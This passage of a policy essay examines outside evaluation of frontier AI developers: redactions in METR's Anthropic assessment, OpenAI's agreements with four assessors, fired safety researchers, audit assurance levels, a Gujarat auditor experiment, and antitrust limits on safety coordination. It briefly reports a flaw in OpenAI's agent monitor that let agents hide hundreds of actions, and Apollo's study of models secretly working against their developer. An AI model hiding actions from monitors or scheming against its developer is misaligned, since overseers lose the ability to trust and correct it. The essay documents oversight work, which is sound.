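However, outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could state its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions matter because the estimated acceleration depends on the method. On Anthropic's index of capabilities, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

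Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The roadmap concern is a real safety argument, similar to the case for keeping capability findings from rivals in a race. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and METR's readers cannot tell how much of the redacted material it covers.

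The November redactions do not show how the October terms will work. McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and had begun well before it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, while the terms it announced in October allow redactions only in narrow categories. A better test will come when METR publishes under those terms and Anthropic wants to remove something that fits none of the categories.

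METR has found a useful way to handle a developer's comments on a draft. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic planned changes to its February risk report while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. This let Anthropic correct its mistakes while still letting readers see what METR had originally thought.

### OpenAI's four assessors

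Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which checks the quality of AI evaluations) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside models). OpenAI said the agreements also supported its promise under the White House Accord to have outsiders assess its controls.

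The agreements continue a gradual improvement in what evaluators can tell the public. In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

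The table compares the November agreements with METR's terms at Anthropic and with the Frontier Model Forum's guidance on third-party assessments. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can also ask assessors to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who can redact or delay | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, outside three excluded categories | Anthropic can redact in narrow, agreed categories | METR publishes and may criticise the redactions |
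| Apollo at OpenAI | Both agree on four claims, and on the models and periods to examine | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Apollo publishes its own conclusions and explains how the redactions affect them |
| METR at OpenAI | Both agree on one large training run; METR sets priorities within it | As for Apollo | METR publishes its own conclusions; a second assessment waits until both sides agree on its scope |
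| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance | As for Apollo; no results about models used only inside OpenAI | Transluce publishes its own conclusions about the rest |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Work on monitoring and debugging training runs | As for Apollo | Goodfire publishes what it learns, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Forum guidance | The developer chooses when and how deeply to involve an assessor | Each contract decides | Each contract decides |

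Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its researchers will spend four months at OpenAI, examining whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may withhold material that is technically infeasible to share, risky for security or valuable as intellectual property, but it may not withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names.

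The rule on interviews restricts what Apollo can publish. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, such as from the logs. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn that the missing information concerned a monitor.

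Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of the four assessors and thinks their work is valuable. But he points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy it, which gives Goodfire an unusual reason to stay on good terms with its client.

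Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors has access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides.

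OpenAI is right that there are no settled standards, and four specialists may well find faults that a general inspection would miss. OpenAI was also working with outsiders before the Hugging Face attack made this popular. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked it first for risk assessment in July, partly because of its varied external testing. But Anthropic faced the same lack of standards in October and gave METR more access. The attack also came from models running inside OpenAI, so the lack of access to internal conversations is a serious gap.

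The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is useful mainly for distinguishing three purposes of assessment: confirming a developer's tests, testing the model by different methods, and lending the developer extra expertise. An assessor that lends expertise is hardly checking the developer, yet the developer could truthfully announce that a third party had taken part. The guidance asks for "independence of judgment", but it describes Forum members' practices rather than setting standards, so a developer that let an assessor see only one model for a week could still claim to have followed it.

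Developers have reason to be careful about access and publication. An evaluator's staff could take what they learn to a competitor, and information about a model's risks often also reveals how to build it. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic then became more flexible. METR had asked developers for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions.

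### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, as The Wall Street Journal first reported. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

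Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems easy to monitor.

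OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also answered the allegations in an internal memo, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

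The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve open discussion between those evaluators and its researchers. OpenAI said it agreed. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later. The three regard that agreement and the others as a retreat from Altman's promise.

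Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak secrets, and an employee who works closely with outsiders has more chances to break a rule by mistake. But evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, and the dismissals may discourage employees from doing so even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

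The November terms make the problem worse, because if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who had read about the dismissals might well decide not to contact Apollo. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the staff and the company's secrets, and private interviews of the kind METR proposed would protect staff further.

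### Four levels of assurance

Readers told that a model "passed an independent assessment" need to know how much of the company's information the assessor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are meant to make this clear.

| Level | How the auditor works | What it can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Whether a particular system has certain properties, if that information is right | Yes; the best current practice |
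| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | How well the company manages its risks, as well as what one system does | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers the full range of systems and processes | The same, with much less room for error or concealment | No |
| AAL-4 | Checks thoroughly enough to detect serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

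In the case of the switched-off monitor, an AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor and report that it catches 95% of bad behaviour. At AAL-2, the auditor would also look at records of when the monitor was running and interview the people in charge of it. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company had supplied false records. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the companies nearest the frontier.

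The AAL framework came out in January 2026, before embedded evaluation began. METR's position at Anthropic probably comes close to AAL-2, because METR's staff can use internal tools and question employees about the company's practices. OpenAI's agreements give evaluators deep access to some material, including unreleased models and training data. But the agreements cover only selected claims and systems, so the evaluators' conclusions will probably be about as broad as those at AAL-1.

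Most current assessments also lack an expiry date, yet METR's verdict on Anthropic's mid-July models, for example, is little guide to a model that finished training in November. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. They would also extend audits to model theft, misuse, and social harms such as addiction to AI, whereas OpenAI's first phase concentrates on whether models behave as intended.

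In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm, and observe a waiting period when staff move between auditors and developers. A separate non-profit would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. SAFA also plans to accredit auditors, but its founders would decide who could examine them. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain business from compulsory audits, so their case for more auditing deserves careful scrutiny, though rules against conflicts of interest would also bind their employers.

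### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that auditors' incentives matter comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random:

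1. The regulator assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors had invented or adjusted them. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

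The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions follow a bell curve, that would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest threat from the regulator.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI for two reasons. The economists changed several things at once, so they could not show how much each contributed. Engineers could also check an auditor's reading the next day, whereas there is no right answer against which to check an evaluator's opinion of how well a company manages its risks. The people who evaluate AI models have professional reputations to lose and have already criticised their hosts, so fabrication is probably a much smaller problem than it was in Gujarat. In both cases, though, companies can choose who judges them, which many people also blame for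 the failures of the credit-rating agencies.

### Copying Gujarat with few evaluators

A central pool is probably the easiest feature to copy. Anthropic already says that pooled funding would be better, and contributions based on revenue would cost small developers little. But if SAFA's three founders paid equal shares, each would supply a third of the money and could threaten to withdraw it. The multi-year commitments that Nguyen and colleagues propose would help, but someone other than the founders would also have to control the spending. FrontierMath's contract with OpenAI shows that the terms of funding matter as much as its source.

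Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators. It would stop a developer from repeatedly hiring the most optimistic of five, because a random choice would give an average estimate of 6% instead of 2%. But evaluators specialise, and if only one can test properly for biological weapons, there is nobody else to draw. An evaluator also needs weeks to learn how a developer works, and moving it to a rival soon afterwards would increase the fear of leaks. A draw every two or three years, among evaluators with the right skills and no financial tie to the company, would be more practical than one for each model. Developers would also have to give up the power to approve members of an evaluator's team, except on security grounds, because they could use it to undo the draw.

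Repeat checks would work even with one developer, because their effectiveness depends on the number of tests, not the number of companies. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tests and reports five of them wrongly. A second evaluator that repeats ten at random has a 69% chance of catching at least one of the errors. AI is easier to recheck than a chimney in one respect, because a developer can save the exact model that the first evaluator tested, while the smoke from an earlier inspection is gone.

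The Frontier Model Forum warns that repeating a test can require a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and that a model's answers vary from run to run. Developers would therefore have to keep each tested version and its settings. The Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold. This uses limited time well, but the first evaluator could predict which results would be checked, so the second should also pick some at random. A bonus for accuracy could be based on the same checks. It would suit measurements such as the share of attacks a model refuses, but not judgements about whether a catastrophe is likely.

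An evaluator depends on the developer for access to a closed model no matter who pays, whereas Gujarat's auditors could measure a chimney's emissions with their own instruments. A pool would therefore need standard access terms that every member accepts before it knows which evaluator it will get. METR's terms at Anthropic are a reasonable starting point.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish a factory or shut it down, and better audits helped it decide which factories to look at. A voluntary pool would have no such authority behind it.

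## Whether competition law helps or hinders shared safety standards

SAFA and a pool that pays evaluators and sets the same access terms for every developer are both agreements between competitors, which draw scrutiny under American competition (antitrust) law. Amodei thinks this law hinders some useful cooperation on safety. But it is also one of the few tools a small developer could use against a standards body that its largest rivals control.

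### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost any business contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. As Holland & Knight explain, they condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including those between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. A good motive is no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which the Supreme Court laid out in three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

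1. The party suing shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The companies then have to show that the agreement also helps competition.
3. The party suing can still win by showing that the companies could have got the same benefit in a less harmful way.

A joint safety standard normally gets this fuller examination because it can help competition. Customers who cannot judge a model's safety may stick with a famous brand, but a trusted certificate would let them compare an unknown developer's model with Google's. A standard would harm competition if it excluded safe products or cost too much to meet. Under the third step, an expensive test would be harder to defend if a cheaper one found the same faults.

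The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but states and private parties can also sue, so a friendly federal government does not remove the legal risk. A private party that wins normally collects three times its losses. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action (a lawsuit on behalf of a large group) against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging an agreement to slow AI down. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the complaint cites Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and public support for it from executives at competing developers. Praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, but the companies still have to pay lawyers to answer the claim.

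### Agreeing on a test and agreeing on a release date

Developers who share a common safety test can each still decide what to build, what to charge and when to launch. If they also agree on timing, they are no longer free to choose their own launch dates, and customers have to wait. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) considers a coordinated pause, in which developers tell one another when a model fails a safety threshold and all stop work on models of that type until they have reduced the risk. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as a restriction on output.

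The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider this defence because the defence assumed that competition itself was unreasonable. It added that such arguments belong in Congress, which can exempt an industry. Amodei's case for pacing similarly holds that competition makes developers careless, so they should agree to compete less on speed. Under the 1978 ruling, this argument would probably not persuade a court, even though AI may be far more dangerous than a badly designed bridge. That greater danger is a reason for Congress to act.

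A developer that slows down alone has made no agreement, so Anthropic's 14-day waiting period raises no problem. The legal status of OpenAI's charter is less clear. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that gets close to artificial general intelligence first. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the help, which could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output.

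A rule that members may not release a model until it passes a test falls somewhere between a product standard and an agreement to hold back output. It delays some releases, but so does any standard that keeps faulty goods off the market. The rule would be easier to defend if a developer could launch as soon as it had fixed the fault. A fixed 60-day wait for everyone, whatever the tests found, would look much more like an agreement to hold back output.

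### The letter about boilers

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device for boilers. A boiler that runs short of water can explode, so the society's code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water drops to the lowest visible point on a gauge. The code was voluntary, but 46 states had adopted it. A company called McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, whose device had a time delay, won over one of its important customers. McDonnell & Miller responded through the society:

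1. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for an insurance company. They planned a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay met the code, and Hardin suggested changes to the draft.
2. The society's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as the procedure allowed. He wrote the answer without referring it to the rest of the subcommittee, and a staff member signed it.
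3. The answer implied that a time delay was dangerous. The code did not forbid one, since a manufacturer could position the device to cut off the fuel early enough.
4. McDonnell & Miller's staff showed the letter to customers as proof that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

In 1972 a former customer told Hydrolevel about the letter, and Hydrolevel complained. James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, did not vote on the complaint but helped write a key sentence of the reply, which confirmed the intent of the first letter.

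Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller's owner and Hardin's employer settled, but the society kept fighting the case, arguing that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Supreme Court held the society liable by six votes to three, because the two men had acted with authority that the society appeared to give them. The Court reasoned that a body that may have to pay damages has a strong incentive to supervise the people who speak for it. The ruling came 11 years after the letter.

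A body like SAFA could repeat this without changing its standard. Suppose the standard required safeguards to stop dangerous answers "before they reach the user", and a small developer's filter checked each answer just before displaying it. A committee chairman employed by one of the founders could tell a bank in a letter that a filter complies only if it checks the user's request. The bank would probably drop the small developer without asking for a second opinion.

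*Hydrolevel* implies several protections against this:

- Nobody whose employer sells a competing product should help to write the question or the answer. James's decision not to vote was too little.
- A panel should issue interpretations, so that one person cannot speak for the whole body.
- The body should publish who asked, and let any developer whose product is at stake reply before it answers.
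- People who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

### The packed meeting

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the tubes that carry electrical wires through buildings. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt almost unchanged. Many insurers and inspectors also refuse products that fall outside it. The code approved steel tubes, and in 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic ones, proposed adding those too. Plastic tubes were cheaper to install, but steel producers said they might give off toxic fumes in a fire. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting.

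Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel tubes, agreed with other steel producers to keep plastic out. Together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote. Allied's 155 recruits included sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel group spent more than $100,000 to register its voters and get them to the meeting. There, leaders with walkie-talkies told them where to sit and how to vote. Few had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion, and none of them spoke. The plastic tubes lost by 394 votes to 390, so five fewer recruits would have reversed the result.

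The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel group had got round the rules without breaking them. Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in damages, before tripling. Allied replied that influencing a code that governments adopt is a form of lobbying, which antitrust law does not punish. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Allied had helped make the decision inside a private body whose members had commercial interests in the result, and it was liable for the code's effect on sales even where no government had adopted it. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on "objective expert judgments" and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing them.

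A shared evaluation body can guard against packed votes by counting a company, its affiliates and anyone whose attendance it pays for as one voter, and by closing the list of voters well before a meeting. No single type of member should have a majority. A vote to overrule the technical panel should come with technical reasons, and an appeal board should be able to reverse a result when members have followed the wording of a rule but defeated its purpose.

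Neither ruling bars competitors from writing a standard or entitles every rival to a vote. But in both cases a small group got its way despite the association's broad membership. SAFA would start with three founders, who could get their way without recruiting anyone.

### The dispute over a waiver

In September, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination on pacing are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He asked for a narrow waiver to cover "certain kinds of safety conversations". That waiver would cover the part of his plan least likely to need one, and would not necessarily allow companies to agree on limits to the pace of development, which most need a waiver.

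Three days after the essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said he did not think OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed a waiver to discuss safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said the same day that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at once. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging".

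Ferguson's suspicion resembles Gomez's charge of a cartel, but Ferguson had also been pleased with the existing market. In August he called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A pacing agreement would reduce the activity he took as a sign of health.

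The Justice Department has been a little more open. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but warned companies about sharing information and collaborating unlawfully. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who by then led the antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, though nobody had asked for a meeting by then. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* adds that the administration was considering updating its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks.

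*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This goes well beyond asking for permission to hold certain conversations, and it makes Ferguson's worry harder to dismiss.

Earlier in 2026, before Amodei's essay, some senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). In mid-November, antitrust experts were still discussing an exemption as something Congress might enact. It would face opposition from both Republicans and Democrats. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, answered "no, no, no" to proposals for an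 exemption and for letting the companies help write their own rules.

### Legal routes without a waiver

Companies that want to cooperate can already use several laws and procedures. Felstead and Mondaq discuss all of those in the table except the 2004 law on standards bodies, which extended the research act.

| Route | What it suits | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | The rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages if the companies notify the government | Excludes agreements that restrict output |
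| Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 | Writing standards | The same protection for the standards body | Does not protect the companies taking part; the body must be open and balanced and allow appeals |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Signs of cyberattacks, and defences against them | An exemption from antitrust law | Unclear how far it covers other dangers from AI |
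| 2014 government guidance on cyber threats | Technical information about attacks | Reassurance that sharing is unlikely to raise concerns | Does not bind courts or private parties |
| Justice Department business review, or FTC advisory opinion | One specific plan | The agency's view of that plan in advance | Takes effort to obtain and does not stop private lawsuits |

These routes cover most of what the Frontier Model Forum does and much of what SAFA plans. The 2004 law fits a standards body best, but SAFA might not qualify if its founders kept control of the decisions. To qualify, they would have to adopt some of the safeguards that *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube* suggest. The 2015 act is a less secure basis for a permanent warning system because Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025.

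None of the routes protects an agreement to slow down. Companies that want to slow down together can jointly lobby for a law that requires it, because genuine joint lobbying is lawful and obeying a law is not a deal with rivals. Federal supervision can also help, since courts have held that antitrust law gives way where the SEC closely supervises the rules of stock exchanges. Hassabis's federally supervised body might one day get similar treatment if Congress gave its supervisor enough power, but SAFA, which has no federal oversight, could not expect it.

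### Guidance, an exemption or neither

Most antitrust specialists who have joined the debate oppose an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, and Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, both think existing law is enough. Kanter argues that it does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, agrees that companies have more freedom to cooperate under existing law than the debate over an exemption suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

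The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of specialists in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common answer was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from official guidance. One respondent warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to agencies weighing safety against competition at all, arguing that they have no expertise in safety and might soon be weighing other social goals too. At least one accepted that explicit coordination would need either guidance or an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the respondents and did not name them, so their answers are a rough guide to expert opinion.

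Supporters of guidance reply that legal uncertainty is harmful even when companies would win in court. Felstead thinks cautious developers may avoid lawful cooperation because they fear the cost of an investigation, and suspects this is partly why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025. The agencies issued general guidance on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew it in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be willing to replace the guidance. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, wants new guidance to presume that genuine joint ventures in AI research and testing help competition.

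Guidance would be enough for testing, but it could not protect companies from private lawsuits over a pause. Felstead would therefore amend the research act to allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability, through a transparent process with a time limit and a review. This is better than a general waiver because the companies would have to identify the danger first. Congress should also preserve outsiders' right to sue over unfair standards. Hydrolevel and Indian Head could challenge much larger opponents only because antitrust law applied to standards bodies. A broad exemption could leave a small AI developer able to complain only to the body itself.

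### European law

A body that worked in Europe would also have to comply with EU law, which bans agreements that restrict competition unless they bring benefits that consumers share, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no concern if every competitor in the affected market can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A body that misses one of these conditions may still be acting legally, but it has to justify its standard in detail. SAFA would have trouble meeting these conditions if only its founders wrote the rules or if members had to follow them.

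In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on technology that cleans diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission accepted other parts of their cooperation, including a standard opening for the tanks that hold exhaust-cleaning fluid. AI developers could break the law in the same way if they agreed that safeguards must stop 90% of attacks and also that none of them would try to do better.

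### What developers can safely do together

The next table shows how these rules apply to the main kinds of cooperation under American law. The legality of each agreement depends largely on its details, and no court has yet ruled on one between frontier developers.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning one another about attacks, flaws and incidents | Low | It resembles the sharing that the 2014 guidance accepts, if companies leave out prices and plans |
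| Designing and publishing a voluntary test | Low | Each developer still makes its own decisions |
| Paying a neutral body to test models and issue certificates | Low to moderate | The risk rises if outsiders cannot get tested or appeal |
| Promising not to release a model until it passes | Doubtful | It is a safety standard, but it also delays products |
| Refusing to supply or deal with uncertified developers | Doubtful to high | It could be an illegal boycott |
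| Sharing release dates or training plans | High | It makes it easy to coordinate without a formal agreement |
| Agreeing to limit computing power or delay the next generation of models | Very high without a law | It restricts output directly |

Large developers face a greater risk of a lawsuit because they have more money to pay damages, and because an agreement between a few small companies can rarely harm a whole market. The withdrawn guidelines reflected this by treating most collaborations as safe if the participants together held no more than 20% of the market. A group of start-ups sharing a test range would have qualified for that protection much more easily than Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

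Legal uncertainty probably burdens small developers more than large ones. Legal advice takes a larger share of a small budget. A small company that joined an illegal agreement could also have to pay the other members' share of the damages, because American antitrust law lets a winning plaintiff collect the full award from any one defendant, who cannot make the others contribute. Courts triple the damages in such cases, so if customers had lost $100 million, the award would be $300 million, six times the budget of a developer that spends $50 million a year. Its lawyers might sensibly tell it to stay out of a body whose rules were legally doubtful, and larger companies would then write those rules.

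Small developers would gain most from clear official guidance on testing, which would save them much of the legal cost. Exempting the whole body from competition law would help them less, because the risk of losing a lawsuit over an unfair standard gives SAFA's founders a financial reason to let outsiders take part and to hear their appeals.

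## What shared safety bodies did in other industries

Competition law would probably let AI developers set up a shared body that tests models and issues certificates, but it is less clear that this would make anyone safer. Nuclear operators, chemical companies, bond issuers and brokers have been subject to private bodies of roughly this kind, with very different results.

| | Nuclear: INPO | Chemicals: Responsible Care | Bonds: credit-rating agencies | Brokers: FINRA |
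|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Utilities, on a presidential panel's advice | The industry's trade association | Private firms, with official status from the SEC | The brokers' association and the New York Stock Exchange |
| Who pays | Members | Members | Mostly the companies that issue the bonds | Members |
| Inequality | Moderate, and few members competed for customers | Large | Three agencies dominate | Very large |
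| Main sanction | Peer pressure, insurance costs, the regulator | Expulsion, unused in its first decade | A low rating | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| Who sees results | Members, and the regulator in confidence | At first, only the association | Everyone | The public sees disciplinary records but not inspection reports |
| Outcome | Safety improved, for several possible reasons | Probably fewer accidents, but no faster fall in pollution | Ratings failed badly in 2008 | Regular discipline, with serious misses |

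### Nuclear operators as hostages

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended a new industry body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979, and every company with a reactor joined.

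The accident had frightened even uninvolved operators. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", a remark that Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* quotes from Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*. Rees argues that this fear made self-regulation work. The public could not tell a careful operator from a careless one, so another accident at any plant might close plants across the industry. Well-run utilities therefore had a selfish reason to help the worst-run ones.

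INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, with some inspectors on loan from other utilities. It gives the plant a numerical grade and briefs the company's chief executive. Once a year, the chief executives meet in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive would find last place in front of the other chief executives harder to ignore than a written report.

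INPO also had stronger sanctions than embarrassment. Its grades affect what a plant pays the industry's collective insurer. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems. INPO could also go to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It had done so twice by about 2000, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

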